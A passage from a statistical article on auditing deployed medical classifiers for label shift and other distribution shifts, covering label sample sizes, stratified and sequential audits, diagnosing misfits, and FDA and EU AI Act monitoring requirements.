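| Both classes drifted | 30% | 12% | 30% | 64% |
| Covariate shift | 15% | 1.6% | 10% | 44% |

### Comparing the prevalence

The simplest audit labels a random sample of the batch and compares its share of positives with the label-shift estimate. To tell 0.30 from 0.50 with 80% power at the 5% level, the monitor needs

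n = [(1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70) + 0.84 × √(0.50 × 0.50)) / (0.50 − 0.30)]² ≈ 44 labels.

About 13 of the 44 should be positive under label shift, and about 22 if the positives have drifted. Covariate shift implies a prevalence of 0.15, and telling it from label shift takes about 65 labels. Smaller differences require many more labels, about 170 to tell a prevalence of 0.30 from 0.40.

These figures assume that the label-shift estimate is exact. With 500 source cases per class, the estimate has a standard error of 0.03, and accounting for it raises the number of labels needed from 44 to about 53.

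No audit of this kind can detect the case in which both classes drifted, because the prevalence is still 0.30. The audit will agree with the estimate at any sample size, even though the classifier's sensitivity has fallen from 0.70 to 0.60. Agreement is therefore good evidence that the estimated prior is right, but weaker evidence for label shift. This is enough for a monitor who only reports prevalence, but one who also updates each patient's probability of disease needs to know how the positives are distributed across the classifier's outputs.

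### Auditing within score levels

Under label shift, 5.8% of the low-scoring patients would be sick. If the positives have drifted instead, 33% would be. A random sample of 30 low-scoring patients should therefore contain about two positives under label shift and about ten under drift. Rejecting label shift when at least five of the 30 are positive gives a false-alarm rate of about 3% and misses the drift less than 2% of the time. With only 12 labels from low-scoring patients and an alarm at three positives, the audit has the same 80% power as with the 44 random labels.

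The prediction of 5.8% depends only slightly on the estimated prior. If the prior were 0.24 or 0.36 instead of 0.30, the prediction would be about 4% or 7%, still far from 33%.

High scores are much less useful for detecting this drift. Label shift predicts that 75% of them are positive and the drifted reading predicts 82%, so telling the two apart takes about 270 labels, nearly all of the 280 high scores in the batch. Clinics usually follow up the patients whom a classifier flags, so the labels available without an audit are mostly for high scores. These labels do help distinguish label shift from covariate shift, which predicts that only 44% of high scores are positive, and about 17 of them are enough.

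Since we don't know in advance which explanation is true, the audit should include every score level. Thirty labels at each of the three levels, 90 in total, are still too few to detect drift in both classes. That explanation predicts 12% positives among low scores instead of 5.8%, and detecting the difference takes about 160 low-score labels.

### Comparing the classes directly

The audit can also test the label-shift assumption by comparing the scores of audited positives with those of source positives, and doing the same for negatives. If the positives have drifted, 34% of them have a low score instead of 10%, and about 17 audited positives are enough to detect the change. Detecting the drift in both classes takes about 86 positives, and a random audit of batch A would need nearly 290 labels to find that many.

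If the share of positives in the audit sample matches the prediction at every score level, the score distributions within each class must match too. Comparing each class directly then adds nothing new about the scores, but it doesn't depend on an estimated prior, it shows which class has changed, and it works for embeddings and other features that the score ignores.

The test by Maia Polo and colleagues shuffles cases between source and target within each class. It suits a small audit because its false-alarm rate is correct at any sample size. If a class has not changed, its source and target cases are interchangeable, so shuffling them changes nothing on average. With continuous labels, such as survival times, the monitor must first group them into bins, and the false-alarm rate is then only approximately correct.

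They measure the difference between source and target by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when two distributions are the same. It has the convenient property that

total divergence = divergence of the priors + average divergence within the classes.

If the positives in batch A have drifted, the total is 0.62, with 0.51 from the change in the priors and 0.11 from the changed positives. In high dimensions, the method needs a classifier to estimate these quantities, and a small audit has too few labels to train one. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest first training a classifier to tell source from target, using the plentiful unlabeled inputs. The audit then uses that classifier's output as a single feature.

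In two image collections and a set of product reviews where only the class frequencies had been changed, the test correctly found no change within the classes. Real monthly credit records from Brazil violated the label-shift assumption. The features of both people who fell behind on a debt and people who did not drifted from the start of the data in August 2019, months before the pandemic.

In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022), Schrouff, Harris and colleagues trained a classifier of skin conditions on patients in two American states and tested it on 1,843 labeled cases from Colombia. The gap in accuracy between age groups rose from about 1 percentage point to nearly 13. The Colombian patients were older, and the frequencies of three conditions differed even after adjusting for age and sex.

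Label shift allows the conditions to differ in frequency, but the images also differed among patients with the same condition, age and sex. Among women over 65 with one of the conditions, the median number of images per case was three in the American data and five in the Colombian data. Differences in how clinics photograph patients may explain part of the shift. Schrouff and colleagues compared only the average of a one-number summary of the images, so a passed test would have been weak evidence for label shift, but the rejection is evidence against it.

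### The number of labels per class

An audit of the whole batch can miss a failure in one class. Han and colleagues calibrated prediction sets, which are lists of possible classes, on clip art and then applied them to photographs of household objects. The lists contained the right class for 98% of all photographs, but for only 19% of those in the worst of the 65 classes.

To prevent this, they use labeled target cases to set a separate threshold for each class. A case's list includes a class if the case's score for that class is below the class's threshold; lower scores mean a better fit. Each threshold should cover at least 90% of the target cases in its class, with 95% confidence that this holds for all classes at once.

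This requires a minimum number of labels per class. The highest threshold that *m* labeled cases from a class can support is their largest score. That threshold covers less than 90% of the class only if all *m* scores fall in the lower 90% of the class's distribution, which has a probability of 0.9^m. Han and colleagues divide the permitted error of 0.05 by twice the number of classes. With two classes, that leaves 0.0125 for each. Since 0.9^41 is 0.0133 and 0.9^42 is 0.0120, the minimum is 42 labels per class. With 60 classes, it is 74 per class, or 4,440 labels in total.

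When a class has fewer labels, the method sets its threshold to infinity, so every list includes that class. The guarantee still holds, but the class's presence on a list is uninformative. Ordinary calibration, without the joint 95% confidence, needs only nine labels per class for a finite threshold.

Setting a precise threshold requires far more labels than setting a finite one. For two classes, keeping the true coverage between 90% and 95% takes roughly 550 labels per class. Han and colleagues prove that the number per class grows with the logarithm of the number of classes and with the inverse square of the tolerated error, so halving the error takes four times as many labels. They also prove that, when the number of labels per class is fixed in advance, no method of setting the thresholds can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

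An experiment with 60 kinds of human movement compared thresholds based on target data with thresholds based on source data. With 19 target labels per class, the source-based thresholds gave better coverage in the weakest tenth of the classes (79% compared with 76%). The target-based thresholds overtook them only at about 42 labels per class. A small audit may therefore be enough to check a calibration based on source data but not to replace it.

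### Choosing which cases to label

In a simple random sample, every case has the same chance of selection, and the monitor can use the shares directly. A stratified sample fixes the number of labels at each score level, which guarantees labels where they are most informative, but the monitor then has to correct for the sampling design.

Suppose the monitor labels 30 cases at each level of batch A and finds 2 positives among the low scores, 9 among the medium ones and 22 among the high ones. The raw share of positives is 33/90 = 0.37, which is too high because the design favors high scores over low ones. Weighting each level by its share of the batch gives

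0.52 × 2/30 + 0.20 × 9/30 + 0.28 × 22/30 = 0.30.

The stratified audit has a standard error of 0.037, compared with 0.048 for a random audit of 90 labels. A random audit would need about 155 labels to be as precise.

Comparisons within a class need the same correction. Each labeled case with a medium score represents 6.7 cases in the batch, while each with a low score represents 17.3 and each with a high score 9.3. With these weights, 20% of positives have a medium score, the same as in the source data. Without them, the share is 27% (9 of the 33 audited positives), which makes the positives seem to have drifted. In general, a case's weight is one divided by its probability of selection, so the monitor should record that probability when drawing the sample. No weight can make up for cases that had no chance of selection.

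Random audits need more labels when a class is rare. If 1% of cases are positive, finding the 17 positives needed above takes about 1,700 random labels. Han and colleagues give a safe rule for the number of random labels, which is twice the number needed from each class, divided by that class's prevalence. For the two-class thresholds, splitting the permitted error further raises the minimum from 42 to 49 per class. The rule then gives about 330 random labels at a prevalence of 0.30 and 9,800 at 0.01.

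One simulation used 345 classes, with the most common ten times as frequent as the rarest. It drew labels at random, as many as would have been enough if they were spread evenly across the classes. On average, 59% of the classes still got too few.

A monitor can find rare positives faster by labeling mostly high-scoring cases, but these are the positives that the classifier still recognizes. If the drift has moved positives to low scores, such an audit will mostly miss them. It is better to find positives through a source that does not depend on the classifier, such as a cancer registry. Such an enriched sample cannot be used to estimate prevalence, but if its positives are representative, it can show how positives now score.

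### Labels only for flagged or referred cases

In practice, people often label only the cases they already suspect. If label shift holds in batch A but only patients with medium or high scores get a diagnostic test, 270 of the 300 positives receive a label. Of these, 210 have a high score, so the apparent sensitivity is 0.78 instead of 0.70. Only 210 of the 700 negatives receive a label, and 70 of those have a high score, so the apparent specificity is 0.67 instead of 0.90. Someone who compared these figures with the source data would wrongly conclude that the score distribution had changed in both classes.

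Labeling a random 5% of the low scores, or 26 patients, would fix this, because each could then represent 20 patients. But weights based on the score cannot correct for selection that depends on something else. Suppose doctors refer half of the sick low-scoring patients for a test, because they have symptoms, and a tenth of the healthy ones. Under label shift, that gives 15 positives and 49 negatives, so 23% of the labeled low scores are positive instead of 5.8%. Someone monitoring the model could easily mistake this for the drifted reading.

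The safest protection is to choose the audit cases with a random number generator and label every one, including patients with no symptoms. If some of the selected patients refuse the test or cannot be found, the monitor should report how many and calculate the result twice, first counting all the missing cases as positive and then counting them all as negative.

### Labels that arrive one at a time

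An audit that checks each label as it arrives can sometimes stop early. Choi's test multiplies the ratios of corrected to old probabilities and rejects the old ones when the product passes 20. Choi estimates the typical waiting time as the logarithm of 20 divided by the average amount each label adds to the product's logarithm. If label shift holds in batch A and the probabilities are corrected to a prior of 0.30, this gives about 29 labels.

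If the positives have drifted and the true prior is 0.50, the same test rejects after about 8 labels, so it supports the correction to 0.30 more than three times as fast when that correction is badly wrong. This happens because each ratio equals the importance weight of the observed class (3 for positives, 0.78 for negatives) divided by a number that depends only on the score. The product therefore depends on how many of the labeled cases are positive, but not on which ones. Like the comparison of prevalence, the test cannot detect drifts that cancel.

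As Choi notes, a rejection does not confirm the size of the correction. For the test to be valid, the monitor must fix the correction before seeing the labels that test it, so labels from a pilot audit used to choose the correction cannot count. The source probabilities must also be right. In simulations with a numerical outcome, a test at the 5% level gave false alarms 36% of the time when the true variance was twice what the source model assumed, and 91% when it was four times what the model assumed.

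The monitor can test label shift itself by using the corrected probabilities as the null hypothesis. Among low scores, the null probability of disease is 5.8% and the alternative might be 33%. Each positive label multiplies the product by 0.33/0.058 = 5.7, and each negative label multiplies it by 0.67/0.942 = 0.71. If the positives have drifted, the product typically passes 20 after about 9 low-score labels. To allow for errors in the source rates, the monitor could use 8% as the null probability, which raises the number of labels needed to about 12.

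A different kind of monitor tracks the classifier's average loss instead of testing an assumption about the shift. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this with fewer true labels. A second model labels the unlabeled cases, and the monitor calculates the classifier's average loss against these artificial labels. The monitor then uses a few true labels to estimate how much the artificial ones distort the average loss, and subtracts that distortion. The result is correct on average even if the second model is poor.

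One test of the method used images with increasing noise, with one true label and 15 unlabeled images per step. The classifier's average loss passed the permitted limit at step 600. The method raised an alarm at about step 760, while a monitor that used only the true labels took until step 800, so the method needed about 40 fewer labels. A monitor with no labels never raised an alarm. The reduction depends on how strong the labeling model is. In a test on a language model, the average time to an alarm fell from about 509 steps with the weakest labeling model to 450 with the strongest.

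The guarantee on false alarms requires no assumption about the type of shift, although the experiments allowed a generous false-alarm rate of 25%. But an alarm isn't evidence against label shift, because a change in the priors can also increase the loss. The example classifier is right for 88% of source cases and would be right for 84% of batch A if label shift holds.

### Combining labeled and unlabeled data

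Once the monitor has some labels, it seems wasteful to estimate the prevalence from the scores alone. Vaz and colleagues take a weighted average of the ratio estimate and the share of positives among the labeled target cases:

combined estimate = w × ratio estimate + (1 − w) × labeled share,

where w is the labeled share's mean squared error divided by the sum of both errors. The more precise estimate therefore gets more weight. On five datasets with 10 to 50 target labels, the combined estimate was about as good as the better of the two when one was much better. When they were equally good, its error was about 1/√2, or 71%, of theirs.

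Batch A has so many scores that a few labels improve the estimate only slightly. With 50 labels, the weight w on the score-based estimate is 0.82, and the standard error falls from 0.030 to 0.027. The audit would need about 230 labels for the labeled share to be as precise as the score-based estimate.

Combining the two estimates also assumes that the score distribution within each class has not changed, so it can hide the disagreement that the audit should reveal. If the positives in batch A have drifted, 50 random labels will give a prevalence estimate of about 0.50, but the combined estimate is 0.33, with a misleadingly small standard error. The monitor should compare the two estimates first and combine them only if they agree. Agreement does not justify combining them if the audit is too small to detect a disagreement.

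*Generalized Bayes Quantification Learning under Dataset Shift* (Fiksel, Datta and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that doesn't assume label shift between source and target. It uses the labeled target cases to estimate the classifier's error rates in the target population, and the unlabeled ones to estimate how often the classifier predicts each class. A Bayesian model combines these to estimate the class priors. In the drifted reading of batch A, the audit would show a sensitivity of 0.46 instead of 0.70, and the adjusted count would be (0.28 − 0.10)/(0.46 − 0.10) = 0.50, which is correct.

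The method allows class frequencies to differ between the labeled cases and the rest of the population. It requires only that cases of each class look the same in both groups. For example, labels from hospital deaths can help estimate the causes of deaths at home if each cause produces the same symptoms in both places. Labeling only flagged cases violates this condition because the selection depends on the score.

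Fiksel and colleagues studied 7,841 deaths in India, Mexico, the Philippines and Tanzania. For each country, they trained classifiers on the other three to assign each death to one of five broad causes, using a list of 168 reported symptoms. The symptoms associated with a given cause differed visibly between countries, so the label-shift assumption did not hold. In nearly every case, correcting the predictions with error rates from the training countries, as label-shift methods do, gave worse results than leaving them uncorrected.

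Adding 25 local labels (five per cause) did not improve on the uncorrected predictions, but adding 100 improved on them greatly for every country and classifier. One likely reason is that the model starts from the assumption that the classifier is nearly perfect, and 25 labels are too few to move its estimates far from that assumption.

Estimating local error rates has little advantage in batch A if the audit is a random sample. With 50 labeled positives and 50 labeled negatives, the corrected count in the drifted reading has a standard error of about 0.12, compared with 0.05 for the plain share of positives among 100 random labels. The method is most useful when the labels come from a convenience sample with unrepresentative class frequencies.

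### Wrong and late labels

Errors in the audit labels can look like drift. Suppose the reviewers recognize every sick patient but call 5% of healthy ones sick. Under label shift, they would report 10% positives among the low-scoring patients instead of 5.8%, and 10% is close to the 12% predicted if both classes had drifted. False positives matter most among these patients because nearly all of them are healthy. If the reviewers' error rates are known, the monitor can correct the reported share with the adjusted-count formula.

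The source labels may also come from a different procedure than the audit labels, such as a biopsy instead of a reading of the image. A difference between source and audit may then reflect the procedure rather than the patients. To separate the two explanations, the audit's reviewers can relabel some source cases mixed in with the target cases. They should not see the classifier's scores, because if they lean toward the classifier in doubtful cases, they will find too few positives among the low scores and hide the drift the audit is meant to detect.

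When reviewers are unsure, forcing them to choose one label discards information. Fiksel and colleagues instead let a label be a set of probabilities, such as 70% for one cause of death and 30% for another. In their simulations, this uncertainty lowered the accuracy of the estimated class frequencies by at most about 10%.

When labels are delayed, the ones that arrive early are rarely a random subset. A positive test can confirm a disease within days, while ruling it out may take months of follow-up. Suppose that after a month, 80% of the sick patients in batch A have labels but only 20% of the healthy ones do. Under label shift, 20% of the labeled patients with low scores would then be positive. Checking labels in order of arrival also invalidates sequential tests, which assume that a case's label doesn't affect when it enters the test. The monitor can choose the audit cases at the start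 and wait until all of them have completed the same follow-up, or process the labels in the order the cases were selected.

When labels take months to arrive, the audit result describes an older population. The Brazilian credit labels recorded whether someone fell behind on a payment in the following three months, so the labels for February 2020 depended on events after the pandemic had begun. An audit of February's cases could not have been complete before May.

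### What a clean audit permits

A clean audit can put an upper limit on drift, but it can't show that label shift holds. Suppose 2 of 30 audited low-scoring patients are positive, as label shift predicts. The 95% upper confidence limit for the share of positives is then 19.5%, or about 100 of the 520 low-scoring patients. This rules out the reading in which 33% are positive, but not the one in which 12% are. If 17 of 300 audited patients were positive, the limit would fall to between 8% and 9%, which rules out both readings.

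The same calculation gives ranges for sensitivity and specificity, which the monitor can use instead of guesses to bound the prior. If 35 of 50 audited positives have a high score, the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from 0.55 to 0.82. That is wider than the range of 0.60 to 0.80 assumed earlier for batch A. Narrowing the interval to 0.10 on either side takes about 80 audited positives, which requires about 270 random labels at a prevalence of 0.30.

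The limit applies only to the population the monitor sampled. If thirty low-score labels are spread evenly over five hospitals, each hospital has only six. If all six at one hospital are negative, the share of positives among its low scores could still be as high as 39%. A monitor who suspects that one site has changed should audit that site separately.

The limit also applies only to the period of the audit. A software upgrade the following week can change the images immediately, and a limit calculated before the upgrade does not cover that change, whatever its confidence level. The monitor can plan a new audit after every known change in equipment, referral rules or disease definition, and label a few randomly chosen low-scoring cases every week to catch unannounced changes. At ten labels a week, detecting a drift as large as the one in batch A would usually take one or two weeks, plus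 the wait for the labels.

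## From test results to a decision about the deployed model

After estimating the prior, testing the fit and perhaps auditing some cases, the monitor must decide what to do with the classifier. The table lists the usual combinations of results. An audit is "clean" if the labels match what label shift predicts at each score level. When the label-shift assumption has already failed, an audit is clean if the classifier's error rates are still acceptable.

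| Unlabeled data | Audit | What the results support | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid weights, agreeing estimators, good fit | Clean | The estimated prior, and label shift within the audit's limit on drift | Apply the prior correction and keep labeling a few cases |
| The same | None | Label shift, but also every hidden drift that produces the same scores | Report bounds and buy labels, starting with low scores |
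| The same | Adverse | A conditional shift that the scores could not reveal | Drop the correction, estimate error rates from the audit, restrict use if the classifier misses too many cases |
| Slightly negative weight, within sampling error | None | A class that is rare or absent | Set the weight to zero and keep the raw value on file |
| Conflicting estimators, but a good fit on coarse score levels | None | Poor calibration, or a change within the levels | Check calibration on held-out source data and repeat |
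| Clearly negative weight or misfit (batches B and C) | None | A violation of label shift with an unknown cause | Look for the cause, report bounds, buy labels |
| The same | Clean | A real change that has not made decisions much worse | Keep the classifier in use, but without the label-shift correction |
| The same | Adverse | A harmful change | Restrict use, or stop if no use is safe |

The first three rows assume a test with reasonable power.

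Restricting use means removing the classifier from the decisions where its errors do the most damage. A clinic might still see high-scoring patients first, but have a doctor review everyone with a low score. Since the clinic can easily reverse a restriction, it doesn't need to wait for the audit or know the cause first. Solozobov describes a similar range of responses for fraud and credit, from more manual review to withdrawing the model. But the severity score used to choose the response rises with the number of triggered monitors. Those monitors gave the same readings whether or not the labels had changed, so a high severity score is a reason to investigate but a poor measure of harm.

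### Finding the cause of a misfit

The search can start with the residuals, the differences between the observed and expected shares at each score level. In batch B, medium scores contribute 50.0 of the total chi-square of 62.5. Three levels can show little more than that, but twenty could show a spike at a single score, which may come from software that fills in missing inputs with a default value.

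The next step is to split the batch by hospital, scanner, software version or patient group and fit a separate prior to each part. If every hospital satisfies label shift with its own prior, the combined batch does too, because a mixture of mixtures of the same classes is still a mixture of those classes. A misfit in the combined batch must therefore come from at least one hospital. Suppose batch B came from two hospitals with 500 patients each:

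| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 260 | 100 | 140 |
| Hospital 2 | 190 | 200 | 110 |

Hospital 1 fits label shift perfectly with a prior of 0.30. Hospital 2 has twice the share of medium scores that label shift permits. This excess is 8.9 standard errors, compared with 5.4 for the whole batch.

Splitting the batch can also reveal a problem that the combined test would probably miss. If one of ten hospitals with 100 patients each has a medium share of 0.40 and the others have 0.20, the share in the combined batch is 0.22. The combined test detects this shift only about 19% of the time. Testing each hospital separately, with a Bonferroni correction for ten tests, detects the problem more than 90% of the time. Each group's source cases should come from a similar group where possible. If older patients always had more medium scores, comparing them with source patients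 of all ages would produce a false alarm.

The timing of a change also helps identify its cause. A jump in the medium share on the day of a software upgrade suggests that the upgrade caused it, while a slow rise is more typical of a changing population. But a technical change and a population change can coincide. Schrouff and colleagues note that a new device may produce different images and also reach different patients, if some groups have better access to it.

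When a software upgrade is the suspected cause, the monitor can run archived source cases through the new version. The labels of these cases are known, so this measures the new class-conditional distributions without any target labels. If the upgrade blurred both classes equally, as in the earlier scanner example, batch B would fit a prior of 0.31. This doesn't work for a new scanner, because nobody can rescan last year's patients.

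To find out whether a class absent from the source has appeared, someone has to look at the cases. If 125 patients with a new disease caused the excess in batch B, they make up 42% of the medium scores. A doctor who examined ten randomly chosen medium-scoring cases would then have a 99.5% chance of seeing at least one of these patients.

| Cause | Possible trace in unlabeled data | What can look the same |
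|---|---|---|
| Fault in the data pipeline | Missing values, duplicate records, a spike at one score | A real change in which data doctors record |
| New scanner or software | A sudden change on a known date | A change of patients at the same time |
| Class absent from the source | A group of embeddings far from all source cases | An unusual form of an old class |
| Change at one site | A misfit there and a good fit elsewhere | A different cause at the same site |
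| Drift in one class | An excess or shortage at some score levels | Drift in the other class |
| New definition of the disease | None | No change at all |

Unlabeled data can thus locate a misfit by date, site and score level, but they usually can't identify the class that changed.

Even with labels, the cause of a fall in performance can remain ambiguous. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, give an example with a model that predicts a number y as φ times the input x. In one case, a label shift, y causes x and the average of y moves from μ₁ to μ₂. In the other, a covariate shift, x causes y and the average of x moves by the same amount. The mean squared error changes by (1 − φ)²(μ₂² − μ₁²) in both cases. They conclude that working out how much each shift contributed requires knowing which variables cause which.

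With that knowledge and labeled data, they switch each part of the distribution from its source form to its target form, measure the change in performance, and average the changes over every order of switching. These averages are called Shapley values. In the drifted reading of batch A, accuracy falls from 88% to 68%. Changing the prior first lowers accuracy by 8 percentage points, and then changing the positives lowers it by another 12. In the reverse order, changing the positives lowers it by 2.4 points and changing the prior by 17.6. On average, the prior accounts for 12.8 points of the loss and the drift for 7.2, so fixing how the classifier handles the positives would not restore its old accuracy.

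### Misfit and harm

A strong rejection can leave every decision unchanged. Suppose a change in image processing moves 100 of batch A's patients from a low to a medium score, and the shares become 0.42, 0.30 and 0.28. The chi-square statistic is 62.5, as large as for batch B. If the clinic acts only on high scores, it treats every patient as before, and the sensitivity and specificity are still 0.70 and 0.90. If it sends everyone with a medium score for another test, it must pay for 100 more tests.

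Solozobov cites work by Eck and colleagues on deployed supply-chain models, in which every test for a change in distribution was highly significant but none of the changes mattered to operations. Zhang and colleagues add that some shifts even improve a model's performance.

A batch can pass the test even when the deployed model performs much worse than it would under label shift. The unlabeled scores in batch A fit both readings perfectly, but the high-score rule misses 270 of 500 sick patients in the drifted reading, compared with 90 of 300 under label shift.

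Label shift can also do harm by itself. If the prevalence fell from 10% to 2% and nothing else changed, only 12.5% of patients whose high scores raised an alarm would have the disease, compared with 44% in the source data. A test of the label-shift assumption should pass such a batch, so the monitor needs a separate check on whether the alarms are still worth acting on.

General drift measures do not separate these cases either. A common one, the *population stability index* (PSI), is the sum over all levels of the change in a level's share times the logarithm of the ratio of its new share to its old one. Solozobov mentions a common industry rule that treats a value above 0.2 as drift. The index is 0.09 for batch A and 0.15 for batches B and C, so the rule would flag none of them. It would flag a batch that satisfied label shift exactly but had a prior of 0.50, because the index would be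 0.33.

Dolin and colleagues propose testing for harm separately. Their null hypothesis is that performance has fallen by no more than a tolerance, which the clinic sets according to how large a drop would matter to patients. A second version compares current performance with a fixed minimum rather than its earlier level. Both require target labels. A clinic can reject the label-shift assumption and still find no evidence of unacceptable performance. It needs both results to choose a response.

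### Correcting the weights after a rejection

When a batch violates label shift, applying the estimated prior may be no better than leaving the model uncorrected. In batch B, the result depends on which estimator the monitor uses. Suppose the clinic treats anyone whose probability of disease exceeds 30%.

| Estimator | Prior | Disease at low | At medium | At high | Patients treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
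| Adjusted count, high scores positive | 0.25 | 4.5% | 25% | 70% | 250 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.31 | 6.0% | 31% | 76% | 550 |
| Ratio estimator | 0.33 | 6.7% | 33% | 78% | 550 |
| Adjusted count, medium and high scores positive | 0.42 | 9.3% | 42% | 83% | 550 |

Switching from the first estimator to any of the other three more than doubles the number of patients treated, although the scores are the same. Nothing in the unlabeled data justifies preferring any one of the four estimators.

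Agreeing on a single estimator would not solve the problem. Maximum likelihood gives patients with medium scores a 31% chance of disease, which is right if a blurrier scanner caused the misfit. But if 125 patients with a new disease caused it, only about 54 of the 300 patients with medium scores, or 18%, have the original disease. Changing the prior cannot fix this error, because it comes from the assumed score distributions.

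Retraining on reweighted source cases has the same weakness. Whatever the weights, 20% of the reweighted cases have a medium score, so the new classifier learns from a population that does not match batch B. The monitor should instead report an interval for the prior and the drift limit used to calculate it, such as 0.25 to 0.42 with a limit of 0.10. A new correction makes sense once archived cases or an audit provide new score distributions for both classes.

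### What a monitoring report should state

Readers of a report can't tell from "no drift detected" alone whether the test could have detected any drift. A report on batch A, before any audit, might contain the following.

| Item | Entry for batch A |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Scores within each class have the same distribution as in 500 held-out source cases per class |
| Estimate | Prior 0.30, 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.36 |
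| Test | Excess of medium scores 0, 95% confidence interval −0.036 to 0.036 |
| Power at the 5% level | 76% if the medium share has risen to 0.25, 19% if it has risen to 0.22 |
| Blind spots | Power of only 5% if two fifths of sick patients now score like healthy ones, or if the definition of the disease has changed |
| Bounds | Prior 0.20 to 0.42 if sensitivity is 0.60 to 0.80 and specificity 0.85 to 0.95, before sampling error |
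| Audit | Label 30 random low-scoring patients, with an alarm at five positives and a fixed date for the result |
| Response | After an alarm, a doctor reviews every patient with a low score |

The power entries should describe drifts the clinic has reason to fear, such as a scanner replacement or patients arriving with milder disease. Listing the blind spots keeps readers from treating a passed test as general reassurance.

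The report should also list every summary and subgroup that the monitor tested, including those that passed, and record how often the monitor has checked the data. The drift limits, the tolerance for harm and the response need to be in the report before the results arrive, because it's easy to find a reason to relax them afterwards.

### What regulators ask for

Current rules and guidance call for monitoring after release but leave most of these items to the manufacturer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, recommends a plan for detecting changes in performance and their possible causes, including changes in disease prevalence, shifts in the inputs, corrupted data and changes in how people use the device. The plan should also cover corrective action and how the manufacturer will tell users about the results.

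The draft distinguishes misfit from harm. It says that factors that might change performance "may not always raise concerns about patient harm," so manufacturers should consider their effect on safety and effectiveness. But it lists prevalence changes and input shifts as separate items without explaining how to tell them apart, which is the problem in batch A.

In the same draft, the FDA asks that testing before release include stated hypotheses, a justified sample size, adequate power, control of errors from multiple tests, and results by site and equipment. The monitoring section has no comparable list, but a manufacturer could apply the same requirements to monitoring.

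The draft guidance is nonbinding. The FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan in applications for devices that reach the market because they resemble an existing one. It may make such a plan a condition of authorization for a new type of device or one that needs full premarket approval. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalizing the draft is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal year 2027.

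FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) also invited evidence on how hospitals and companies detect drift, what triggers a closer look and how they respond. The request, which stated that it was not guidance, treats data drift, concept drift and model drift as names for the same thing, although a monitor can detect only some of these changes without labels. The IMDRF, a forum of medical device regulators from several countries, covers routine monitoring and the evaluation of real-world performance in separate sections of its 2026 draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*.

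Correcting the prior may count as a change to the device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a manufacturer can change an approved device without filing a supplement if the change follows a predetermined change control plan and the device remains safe and effective. Such a plan could specify when the manufacturer may correct the prior and which test results rule out a correction.

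The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them. According to the European Commission's summary of Article 72, providers must collect and analyze data on performance and compliance throughout a system's lifetime and include the monitoring plan in the technical documentation. Providers already subject to similar product rules can combine the two sets of requirements. Solozobov points out that the act does not specify how to monitor when labels are missing.

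*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026, amended the act. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that the European Commission must now publish guidance with a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, instead of issuing a binding template. The act still requires a monitoring system and a plan.

Sources disagree about when that duty begins. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists the requirements for high-risk systems as starting on 2 December 2027 for the uses in the act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, which covers medical devices. But according to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems*, the monitoring and incident-reporting duties have applied to some Annex I products since 2 August 2026. A manufacturer should check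 the amended law before relying on the later date.

### Whether statistical validity is worth the labels

Dolin and colleagues argue that monitoring in digital health should use tests with known error rates. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release, and they describe current checks as manual and sporadic. By the time clinicians notice a decline in a model's performance, patients may already have suffered. Much of the proposal requires no labels, since anyone can set a tolerance and a false-alarm rate in advance.

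Showing harm takes more labels than detecting a change. Suppose the clinic will tolerate a fall in sensitivity from 0.70 to 0.60, and the true value is 0.46, as in the drifted reading of batch A. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 77 audited positives for 80% power, or about 155 random labels when half the patients are sick. Detecting the change took only 12 low-score labels. Both numbers rise steeply for a rare disease. If the same drift made a true prevalence of 1.7% look like 1%, the sensitivity test would need about 4,600 random labels, and detecting the change would need more than 500 low-score labels.

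Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that scarce labels are an open problem. In their scheme, a significant change in the data triggers a performance test. A clinic could save labels by waiting until a test on unlabeled data detects a change, but it would then audit the model every winter as prevalence shifts and would miss a new definition of the disease entirely. It therefore has to keep labeling some cases even when the test detects no change.

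They suggest two ways to reduce the work of labeling. One is to use substitutes, such as billing codes, laboratory results or 30-day readmission instead of 90-day. They warn that these can be noisy and can degrade over time, so a change in billing practice might look like a change in the disease. The other is to label the cases about which the model is least certain. That can make the monitor less efficient here, because the patients whom the drifted classifier misses have confident low scores. Auditing medium scores would take about 44 labels, compared with 12 for low scores.

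The case for valid tests is therefore strongest where the disease is fairly common and labels arrive within weeks. Solozobov reports label delays of 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer loans, long enough for the population to change again before an audit is complete. For the rare disease above, a hospital labeling ten low-scoring patients a week would need about a year to detect the drift. A manufacturer could detect it sooner by pooling labels from many hospitals, but only if the same change had occurred at most of them.
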